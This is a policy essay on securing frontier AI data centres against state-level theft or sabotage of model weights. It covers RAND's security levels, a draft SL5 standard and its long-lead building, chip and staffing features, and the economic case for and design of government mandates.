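# Policy levers for AI data-centre security: mandates, incentives and informal pressure

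## Security Level 5 and the features that must be built in early

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in specialised data centres, some with hundreds of thousands of chips. These data centres also store the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a degree of protection that should prevent this theft even when one of the world's most capable states makes it a top priority. Reaching SL5 requires more than better software, because some of the protection is built into the walls, cabling and chips and is hard to add later.

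Companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate. Governments could require them by law to include the slow-to-build features, ask for those features in return for contracts, land or tax breaks, pay for the features with public money, or rely on voluntary standards and informal pressure. Which of these could work depends a good deal on what the features are, how early someone must decide to include them, and who makes that decision.

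### Why a state would steal or sabotage a model

An attacker who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, the attacker needs computing time and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The computing time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). These prices are two years old and better models have replaced both, but running a model is still far cheaper than making one.

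The developer also loses control over who uses the stolen copy and for what. Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that thieves can strip out the safety training a developer adds before release. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on protection at this level.

A state whose own models are just as good has less reason to steal a rival's, but sabotage keeps its appeal, and Thiergart rests much of her case on it. She argues that if AI systems come to do most AI research, progress will compound, and a developer that loses weeks to corrupted data or a damaged model may never catch up, though she grants that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. Slow, hidden sabotage could do similar harm by wasting the developer's resources on models that underperform. This argument relies on a forecast about automated research,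 so it is weaker for anyone who doubts the forecast. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives a simpler motive, which is that adversaries may want to disrupt AI systems on which armed forces, industry or critical infrastructure depend.

The size of model weights helps the defender. The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone, and moving them out of a building unnoticed is hard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes how the research ideas behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Much of the SL5 design relies on the size of the weights, and it protects them better than it protects the ideas.

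### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It used this work to define five Security Levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
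|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on the lookout for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders at the company | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists with state support, one year | Up to $10 million |
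| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The attackers considered at SL5 have ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of those at SL4. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations by the attackers it is designed for, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by its own. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strong protection in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still have its model weights stolen from a forgotten second copy.

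In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Its experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper end of the scale therefore rests on judgement. Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

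RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before paying for the next. But if an organisation may need to climb several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start on them immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the same advice to companies that expect to need the top levels of protection for their research ideas, and they list the slow measures as buildings, staff programmes and checks on suppliers.

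### The draft standard

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation. It brings together security engineers from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches SL5 on the default path. The group's first attempt to address this problem was version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026. It is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of security controls, in this case SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers only requirements with long lead times, and later versions are to add the rest.

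The assumed attacker is the one in the last row of the table. The assumed defender is more particular: an AI developer close to fully automated research, for whom a model is worth more at work inside the company than on sale to customers. That choice explains a design which would make little sense for a public chatbot. (Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether a developer could go on running models for users at all under SL5.)

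The design has an outer part, the SL5 Network, and inner parts, the Weight Enclaves. The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including city offices, if the links between them pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not leave the link unprotected. The Weight Enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, such as those used for training. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Experiments that AI models write and carry out themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

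Hardware caps the bandwidth out of an enclave, so the time needed to steal a full copy of the weights is their size divided by the cap. At a cap of 1 million bits per second, copying a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry about 125,000 characters of plain text per second, enough for a good deal of legitimate work. These numbers are only illustrative, because Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a threshold.

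The cap works only while the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to send across the boundary, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. It cannot protect a research idea that fits in a few lines of code. RAND's experts had already disagreed about rate limits in 2024, with some finding them extremely useful and nearly free, and others finding them useless and harmful to ordinary work. The cap also requires each enclave to lie within a single facility, and anything too big for the capped line has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, training one model across several sites may become infeasible. A developer that wants to do its largest training runs at SL5 may therefore need a single site with enough power and floor space for them, and these are among the first things decided about a data centre.

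### Readiness and activation

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It does not ask anyone to operate at SL5 now. The dates are close to OpenAI's forecast, cited by Thiergart and colleagues, of automated researchers by 2028.

SL5 readiness means that a data centre already has the features that would let its users raise it to SL5 later. The sources often call this "optionality". Activation means moving a ready facility to operation at SL5.

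As a rough rule, only features that take longer than the six months to put in place must exist before the decision to activate. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's own page gives a window of three to six months. If the window were three months, more features would have to be in place beforehand, probably including staff vetting.

Readiness and activation also impose different burdens. Readiness requires some extra spending on shielding and chips, but the data centre can keep serving customers over the internet. After activation, staff work behind an air gap and under escort rules, and every piece of enclave code needs a signature. A company might accept readiness years before it would consider activation.

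### Site and building

Every system with a network path to protected information must be housed in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. They take its construction rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which US agencies follow when building secure rooms for their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. People enter through mantraps, which are small lobbies with interlocking doors that prevent a second person from following the first inside.

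The barrier has to block radio waves too. Working electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals, which an attacker with the right equipment can use to reconstruct secrets such as encryption keys. TEMPEST is the government's name for both this problem and the countermeasures. Red Zones need radio shielding and their own power conditioning, because power lines also leak information. Within the enclaves, each rack that processes protected models needs a shielded enclosure rated at 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. It is not yet settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the developer fears sabotage as well as theft.

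Builders should engineer the TEMPEST measures into the construction from the start, as far as practicable. Gaps weaken a shield, and a data hall has large openings for power, cooling and fire suppression. An engineer can easily change these on a drawing, but in a finished hall the operator would have to shut the machines down, clear the racks and rework the openings one by one, and might then find that the cooling no longer fits around the new enclosures. This is an inference from the requirements, since the draft does not estimate what such a retrofit would cost. IAPS makes the same general point, that building security in at the outset is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and is sometimes the only way.

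Some choices come even earlier, when the operator picks a site, because it is hard to buy more surrounding land after construction. The design calls for layers of fencing and controlled ground around the Red Zone. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is kept in the open, or fifteen if it is locked away. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted.

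A company that only follows today's data-centre standards will not end up with any of these features. The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, finds that outside classified settings those standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions.

### Chips

AI chips, or accelerators, sit in servers next to an ordinary processor, the host, which sends them work. In many systems, an attacker who takes over the host can also read the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control which parts of its memory the host can see, so that even an attacker with full administrator rights on the host could not override it. Data would be encrypted when it enters and leaves the chip, and so would all traffic between chips. Each chip would run only signed code and hold an identity key, installed at the factory,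 that it could use to prove what firmware it is running.

Data inside the chip still has to be readable during calculation. An attacker with physical access could attack the computing cores directly, so the draft calls for tamper protection there too. A chip that detects an intrusion might, for example, erase its sensitive data.

Chip makers have to design such features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. The features cannot be added to a chip after that, so the owner can only replace it. The chips on sale in March 2026 fell short. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks depended on a protected area of the host processor, and commercial chip makers left physical attacks out of the threats they defended against.

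One gap is that an attacker could string together several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would leak. Developers may be able to block this without the chip maker's help by allowing only larger, pre-checked bundles of operations, but this would make the software more complicated.

Operators replace accelerators far more often than they replace buildings, so a data centre that opens with unsuitable chips can get suitable ones at the next change of equipment, but only if somebody persuaded the chip maker to design them years earlier.

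### Staff and suppliers

Preparing staff also takes a long time. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. Checks are repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only people at the highest level may enter one unescorted, so a technician who comes to mend a pump needs an escort.

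A company that waited until activation to start vetting would have no vetted staff to work in the building. It must first set up the vetting programme, put enough people through it and replace those who fail. Thiergart argues that government clearance would not solve this, because it is too slow for the industry and many of the technical staff at these companies are not US citizens. The draft itself expresses doubt that private vetting will be enough against the attacker it assumes.

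Components may be compromised before suppliers deliver them. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that defeats every other protection, and according to IAPS, an attacker could also tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation. The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, security terms that pass down to subcontractors, tests for counterfeits, and physical inspection with methods such as radiography. An operator can still inspect parts later, but only by taking a running system apart, and it cannot retroactively monitor the factory or vet the engineers who designed a component years earlier.

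### What can wait, and who decides

The draft covers only slow items, so it doesn't list what can wait. Activation can probably wait, provided the preparation is done early. At activation, the developer moves the weights into the enclaves, cuts the outside connections, sets the bandwidth cap to suit the model, removes wireless devices and enforces the rules on signed code and two-person approval. Each of these steps depends on earlier work, such as laying out the network with a clean boundary to cut, or building software that can run under the signing rules.

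Which company decides on each feature depends on how the developer gets its computing. Google trains models, designs chips and runs data centres. Another developer may rent computing from a cloud company that leases the hall from a landlord and buys its chips from Nvidia. The table sorts the features by the last convenient time to decide on them and by the company that usually decides. It is an interpretation of the requirements, and actual contracts will divide the decisions differently.

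| Feature | Last convenient moment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site, distance from neighbours, outer fencing | Purchase or lease of the land | Landlord, or the cloud company or developer if it builds for itself |
| Continuous barrier, radio shielding, power conditioning, mantraps | Design of the building | Whoever commissions the building |
| Shielded racks, protected cable routes | Layout of the hall | Operator, together with the landlord |
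| Memory the host cannot read, tamper protection, encrypted chip links | Before tapeout, years ahead of delivery | Chip maker, at the request of large buyers |
| Vetted staff | Well before activation | Developer for researchers, operator for guards and technicians |
| Supplier checks and inspection | Before orders and installation | Whoever buys the equipment |
| Air gap, bandwidth setting, signed code, transfer of weights | Activation | Developer, with the operator's help |

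The draft deals with this chain mainly through contracts. It places duties on the organisation that wants SL5, in practice the developer, which must write the chip features into its purchase contracts and have its suppliers bind their subcontractors. This works only to the extent that the developer has bargaining power. A tenant that takes over a finished hall is too late to have the shielding built in, whatever the lease says. A developer that buys a small share of a chip maker's output is unlikely to change the next design by itself. The provisional list of named contributors to the draft includes the heads of security at OpenAI and at Fluidstack, a cloud company, and the deputy head of security at Anthropic. It includes nobody from Nvidia, although the Task Force says that its participants include chip providers, which it does not name.

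A duty that binds only developers would cover the model weights, the researchers and the software. It would cover the building only if the developer commissions it or signs up as a tenant before the design is fixed. To influence how the building is constructed, a government has to target whoever applies for the building permit, which may be a property company that has never trained a model and does not yet know who its tenant will be. Only a handful of firms design the chips, so there are few to persuade, but a security feature that is not in the design by tapeout, when it is sent for manufacture, has to wait for the next generation of chips.

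## Why companies may not pay for this security on their own

A company that leaves these features out of a new data centre saves money now and risks paying much more later. Whether that is a good bet depends on three numbers. Let *k* be the extra cost of building in SL5 readiness, *q* the chance that the company will need SL5 while it uses the site, and *S* the amount that readiness would then save. S is the cost of the retrofit and the delay that the company avoids, less what it still has to spend on activation. On average, readiness pays if

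q × S > k

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose readiness adds $400 million to the cost of a large site, and the chance of needing SL5 is 20%. If the need arises, readiness saves the company $1.5 billion and saves society (including the company) $10 billion. The company's expected saving is 20% of $1.5 billion, or $300 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't pay for readiness. The expected saving for society is $2 billion, five times the cost.

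| Whose decision | k | q | S | q × S | Build in readiness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $400 million | 20% | $1.5 billion | $300 million | No |
| Society | $400 million | 20% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Company with a $100 million subsidy | $300 million | 20% | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Break-even |
| Company facing a $500 million penalty if it needs SL5 and is not ready | $400 million | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | Break-even |
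| Company that thinks the need more likely | $400 million | 27% | $1.5 billion | $405 million | Yes |

A slightly larger subsidy or penalty would lead the company to build. Society gains from readiness if q is above 4%, while the company gains only if q is above about 27%, so their interests differ only when q is between those figures. A government that estimates q at 2% has no reason to intervene. If it estimates 50%, it may only need to convince the company that the estimate is right. The company's threshold rises if it discounts future savings. At 10% a year, $1.5 billion saved in three years is worth about $1.1 billion today, and the company would need q to be above 35%.

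If the price stayed the same, every company would do better to wait. A company that could delay the decision until it knew whether it needed SL5 would pay the $400 million only in the one case in five where it did. Its average gain would be $220 million, compared with an average loss of $100 million from building now. But the low price lasts only until the design is finished, after which the company would have to retrofit. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the average time from project approval to running chips in the United States at about 24 months. A site approved in late 2026 would therefore open in late 2028, when the SL5 Task Force wants the option of SL5 to exist. Its owner has to decide now, based on a guess about q, the probability that the site will need SL5.

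### What readiness might cost

There appears to be no published estimate of how much SL5 readiness adds to the price of a data centre, or of what an SL5 retrofit would cost. The closest figure is in Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, which says full-scale government-owned SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers whole sites, not just their security. A builder could at least start asking for quotes, since RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 sites for running finished models, provided users accept fixed software and very limited connections.

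The $400 million in the example is about 1% of the cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion spent on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

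The true figure could easily be higher. Liquid cooling, which also affects the design of the building, adds 7–10% to the cost of constructing the facility, according to the industry figures used in Epoch AI's *AI Datacenter Cost Breakdown*. If shielding and the other building features added the same percentage to the whole $14 billion, k would be between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. The company would then need q to be at least 65%, and society would need it to be about 10%. This is only a rough comparison, because the $14 billion includes items such as land, which shielding would not make more expensive, and nobody has shown that shielding costs as much as cooling.

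Construction delays may matter more than the cost of materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt US data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening three months late cost it $178 million, and opening a year late cost about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. If losses scale with size, a site ten times as large would lose $1.8 billion in three months, slightly more than the S in the example, and about $400 million in three weeks. A three-week delay caused by shielding would therefore double the cost of readiness on its own. The model was not built to study security, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but it suggests that a company will consider the construction schedule before the price of shielding materials such as copper mesh.

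A retrofit could cost more than a late opening, because the chips are already in the building and losing value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a company that closed a one-gigawatt site for three months could lose up to $6 billion in revenue, minus what it saved on electricity. A company that accepted this figure would build in readiness even if q were only 7%.

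It would probably first look for a way to avoid the closure, though, such as converting one hall at a time or moving the sensitive work to a site that is already secure. S can't be larger than the cost of the cheapest alternative. Retrofitted defences may also become much cheaper if the defender tolerates small leaks, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues in the context of treaty verification. The published retrofit prices are for other work. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?*, a trade article, gives $4 million to $8 million per megawatt for fitting out an ordinary data centre to run AI, but that figure is of little use for estimating the cost of radio shielding.

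### Harm that falls on others

The example assumes that society has far more to lose than the company. If SL5 becomes necessary before the site is ready, the company can either stop its most sensitive work until the retrofit is complete or carry on without the protection. Stopping costs the company money, while other people bear most of the risk of carrying on. Unless somebody forces it to stop, the company may well carry on and avoid the cost of delay, so its own S could be close to zero.

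Economists call harm of this kind an externality. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, gives the example of an adversary that plants back doors in an AI system to use in a war. The back doors would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. IAPS makes the same argument, citing harm to competitors and national security, and concludes that private firms are likely to spend too little on security.

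A company also keeps its own copy of a stolen model, which limits its losses. It loses sales if the thief competes for its customers, but not if an intelligence agency uses the model for its own operations. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack the public never learns about may harm users and national security without costing the company money or damaging its reputation. Most AI companies have had no duty to report incidents, according to IAPS, which cites OpenAI's decision not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. OpenAI had judged that the attacker was acting alone.

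The argument is weaker for sabotage that spoils a training run, because the developer itself loses months of work and so has a strong reason to prevent it. The developer has less reason to prevent back doors that do nothing until a war.

### Rivals who do not spend

Competition might deter a company from paying for readiness even when it thinks readiness is worth the cost. Suppose the company believes that q is 30%, which makes readiness worth $450 million to it, and readiness costs $400 million. If a rival skips the expense and wins $100 million of business by opening sooner, acting alone would cost the company $500 million, so it declines. It would have built the features if the rival had done the same. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom.

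Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows a company down, and that the expense matters less. In 2025, he estimated that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company acting alone could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of research or annoyed researchers enough to make them leave. He adds that most measures have much smaller effects, so companies can tighten security gradually.

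Anthropic has used the same argument about its own safety policy. It originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it substantially rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalls hoping that such policies would become industry standards or shape legislation. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a weaker promise, and this promise was about pausing development rather than securing data centres. Still, the change shows that competitive pressure affects such decisions even at a company that had volunteered to pause.

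It is less clear how much of this applies to readiness. Nevo says that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, and the "prohibitive productivity costs" that Thiergart expects from government-style limits on sharing information would come only with activation. Competition therefore deters activation more directly than readiness. It still discourages readiness, because construction may take longer and because a developer that expects competition to stop it from ever activating SL5 has little reason to prepare for it.

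The race between AI companies matters least for chip security, because if Nvidia builds better memory protection into a whole generation of accelerators, every customer that buys them gets the protection and shares the cost. But each customer would rather have another one ask for it, and perhaps pay for the design work.

### When the landlord pays and the tenant benefits

So far the example has assumed that one firm both pays k and saves S. Often these roles are split. The law firm Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) treats financiers, builders, equipment suppliers, operators and tenants as separate groups. The firm that commissions the building has to pay for the shielding, but the AI developer, as a tenant, saves money if SL5 becomes necessary.

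The same problem arises with insulation in rented houses, which a landlord will pay for only if tenants will pay more rent. A data-centre landlord may also have to decide on shielding before it has a tenant. Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that the tenant will be a frontier AI developer. Its q then falls from 20% to 5%. Even if such a tenant paid its entire saving as higher rent, the landlord could expect only $75 million in extra rent for shielding that costs $400 million. Society would expect to save $500 million, so the shielding would still be worth building.

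A contract can solve this if the developer signs early enough to order the features and agrees to pay for them. The problem is harder to solve when several vendors share responsibility for a vulnerability, and IAPS lists such vulnerabilities among the most urgent to fix. A landlord that pays for shielded power lines gains little if the operator's racks leak, and the operator faces the same problem if the landlord's walls leak.

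### Reasons to expect companies to pay anyway

Companies do have valuable assets to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train frontier models, including the infrastructure, model weights and other data. Nevo also accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

Companies have also raised their security without a law requiring it. In a policy published in October 2024, Anthropic committed to adopting a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, when its models reached certain capabilities. Companies' security staff also helped with the draft SL5 standard, which is a sign of interest, though their time costs far less than a shielded hall. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

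Companies' public commitments mostly fall well short of SL5. The Google DeepMind plan that Nevo cites aimed only for SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. AI Lab Watch objected in *AI companies aren't planning to secure* that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard made an exception for insiders who could reach the systems that process model weights. Anthropic said its next standard, ASL-4, would protect weights against states, but left the details for later. These criticisms concern older versions of the policies, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

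The decision rule would predict this pattern. Criminals may sell a stolen model or use it to extort the company, and a rival may use it to win customers, so a company has good commercial reasons to reach SL3. But most of the extra benefit of SL5 goes to people outside the company, so the fact that companies have paid for the lower levels is weak evidence that they will pay for SL5.

Current construction is better evidence of whether companies will pay for security than their promises are. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, judged that the new data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Lava Labs, in a report covered by SecurityWeek, also concluded that companies are building AI data centres faster than they are securing them. But a company that had built in shielding might prefer not to advertise it, so the industry may be somewhat better prepared than the public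 evidence suggests.

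## The case for a legal requirement

A mandate is a legal duty that applies whether or not a company wants anything from the government. It can make a company build in readiness even when doing so would lose the company money. In the running example, a company that puts the chance of needing SL5 at 20% loses $100 million on average by building the features, while society gains $1.6 billion. Supporters of a mandate doubt that persuasion can close so large a gap between the company's interest and society's.

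### Why supporters want a law

One argument for a legal requirement is that it would keep competition from discouraging readiness. A company may think readiness is worth the cost but still decide against it, because a rival could skip the features and open sooner. A law that makes both companies build them removes the rival's head start, so a company that wants the features has a reason to lobby for it. This works only among competitors the law covers. An American mandate would not bind a Chinese developer, and it would apply to an American developer's site in the Gulf only if Congress wrote it that way.

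Laws are also harder to drop than company policies. Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause without any outsider's agreement, whereas a legislature has to hold a public vote to repeal a law. However, a government can stop enforcing a law without repealing it.

The third argument is that someone has to guard against harm that no company bears. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made this argument in 2023 when it proposed a statutory security framework for data centres. In *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*, the government claims responsibility for risks that "may not be a priority for any single organisation or sector".

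American supporters add that companies have already had the chance to police themselves. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. After a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the agency that Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggesting that a law could make companies fix the security of their model weights before they train anything more powerful. He also says that China may already be stealing the weights, which is conjecture,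 but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

Warren's and Wiblin's arguments support some binding duty on security, but neither asks for shielded halls or tamper-resistant chips. Requiring features that a company may never use needs further argument. A mandate also makes every company act on the government's estimate of *q*, the chance that a site will need SL5. If the true figure were 2%, each site would spend $400 million to save society $200 million, and a mandate covering twenty sites would waste $4 billion.

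### Whom the duty should bind

Lawmakers usually decide which AI companies to regulate based on the amount of computing used to train a model or on the company's finances. Both tests suit duties about models, but a duty about data-centre buildings has to apply earlier, when there may be no model or tenant yet.

| Test | When the owner knows the answer | Who falls under it | Weakness for a readiness duty |
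|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | When a developer plans the training run | Developers | Comes after the building, and misses landlords |
| Revenue or spending | At the end of an accounting period | Established developers | Misses landlords and well-funded newcomers |
| Electrical power of the site | At the design stage | Whoever builds the site | Catches ordinary cloud sites, and owners may split a site to stay below the line |

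Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues for the computing test in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Regulators often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, so they need a proxy they can measure in advance. Computing is a good proxy because only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs. Belfield grants that the approach would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, weakened the link between computing and capability.

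Several American bills combine the tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. It covers only systems that are offered to third parties, cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Limiting a readiness mandate to systems offered to third parties would defeat it, because the draft SL5 standard assumes a developer whose best model is worth more used internally than sold.

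Power is the best basis for requirements on the building itself, because an owner can hardly design a site without knowing how much electricity it will use. A low threshold would waste effort on sites that will only ever store photographs. A threshold of several gigawatts would cover only the largest training sites and miss smaller ones that hold copies of the same weights. Owners might also divide a 300-megawatt campus into four 75-megawatt buildings with separate permits, so the law would need to count their combined power.

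### Features, results or plans

A mandate can require specific features, such as racks with shielding that blocks 100 decibels, so that builders know exactly what to buy and inspectors can measure whether it complies. But the draft SL5 standard has not settled on that figure, and a legislature that guessed wrong would either waste copper or lock dozens of buildings into weak shielding.

The law can instead require a result, such as a site being able to operate at SL5 within six months of an order. Companies could then choose the cheapest way of getting there, and the law would not need amending each time the technology changed. But nobody can check the result until activation. Even then, a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had failed, because under RAND's definition, SL5 offers only plausible protection.

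Requiring a plan is the lightest option. The company writes down how it would reach SL5, and an auditor checks that it follows the plan. This suits vetting, signed code and the transfer of weights into enclaves, all of which a company can improve year by year. It does little for the walls, because an honest plan can meet the requirement even if its first step is to empty the building and close it for three months.

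Belfield proposes to tighten security duties in stages. Companies would first tell the government how they protect model weights and training runs, and the rules would become stricter and more detailed as models grew more capable. Intelligence agencies would help companies reach SL4 and SL5. This order is sensible for most security measures, but it has a serious drawback for construction, because the strict rules would arrive after the data centres were built.

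The choice between broad principles and detailed rules therefore depends on the feature. Detailed rules make sense for the few features that are very hard to add later, such as shielding, power conditioning, room for fences and the memory protection inside chips, with principles and plans covering the rest. The detailed rules could sit in a technical standard that a regulator updates, so that the law only has to name the standard and the date from which it applies.

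### Sites already under way

If a mandate applied only to sites approved from January 2028, the first compliant buildings would open around January 2030, later than the SL5 Task Force wants. Owners would also have a reason to rush their applications before the 2028 deadline.

Applying the full duty to finished sites would be much more expensive, since owners might have to close halls for the retrofit, and a legislature would probably have to compensate or exempt them. A compromise is to require each feature when it is next cheap to add. A site still being designed would need everything, one under construction would need protected cable routes and whatever shielding the design still allowed, and a running site would need better chips when it next replaced them.

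Requirements for chips need the longest notice. A US Commerce Department rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars, issued in January 2025, offers a model. Its software ban starts with model year 2027 and its hardware ban with model year 2030, because carmakers need longer to redesign hardware. A similar rule for AI chips could announce the required protections several years before they apply to new sales. It would also assure chip makers of demand for the protections, since customers could not buy new chips without them.

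### Who pays, and the penalty for refusing

Unless the law provides public money, the owner pays first and tries to recover the cost from tenants, who try to recover it from their own customers. Owners can do this more easily under a mandate than if they volunteer alone, because their competitors face the same expense. Small sites could still be at a disadvantage. If most of the $400 million in the running example were a fixed cost, readiness would add about 9% to the price of a 100-megawatt site, compared with 1% for a one-gigawatt site.

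The penalty has to exceed what a company saves by ignoring the law, which averages $100 million in the running example. A fine slightly above $100 million is enough if the regulator catches every offender, but it has to exceed $200 million if the regulator catches only half. A company that would keep operating without protection when it was needed loses almost nothing by not preparing, so its fine would have to exceed $400 million even if every offender were caught.

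A single fine of $1 million would add little to the cost of building. A fine of $1 million a day would reach $100 million after about three months, but the walls would be finished by then. A regulator could instead forbid the owner to switch on the chips until the building passes inspection. A three-month delay would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site far more than readiness does, and the owner would know this before construction began.

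### A sample duty

A short law that combined these choices might read as follows. The wording and numbers are only illustrative.

The duty would apply to any site designed to supply 100 megawatts or more to AI chips, and neighbouring buildings under common control would count as one site. Whoever applies for the building permit would have to build the site to the shielding, power and access standard in force on the day of the application. A developer that trains or stores a frontier model at the site would have to keep a plan for operating there at SL5 within six months of an order, and rehearse the plan every year. Nobody could switch on AI chips in a hall until an inspector had tested the hall. An owner could instead register the site as closed to frontier models, and no developer could then train or store such a model there.

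The duty works fairly well in the first case, a one-gigawatt site that a developer builds for itself, because the same company applies for the permit, pays for the shielding, writes the plan and benefits if it ever needs SL5. Its main worry would be the inspection, since even a three-week wait for an inspector could cost as much as all the features together. The inspector would therefore need to test each hall as soon as the builders finished it. The duty also doesn't cover the chips, so the law would need a separate duty on chip makers.

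Suppose a landlord builds the same site before finding a tenant. Without paragraph 5, the landlord must pay for shielding however unlikely a frontier developer is to move in. Society still gains from the shielding if the chance is one in four, as in the earlier example, but breaks even at one in five and loses money below that.

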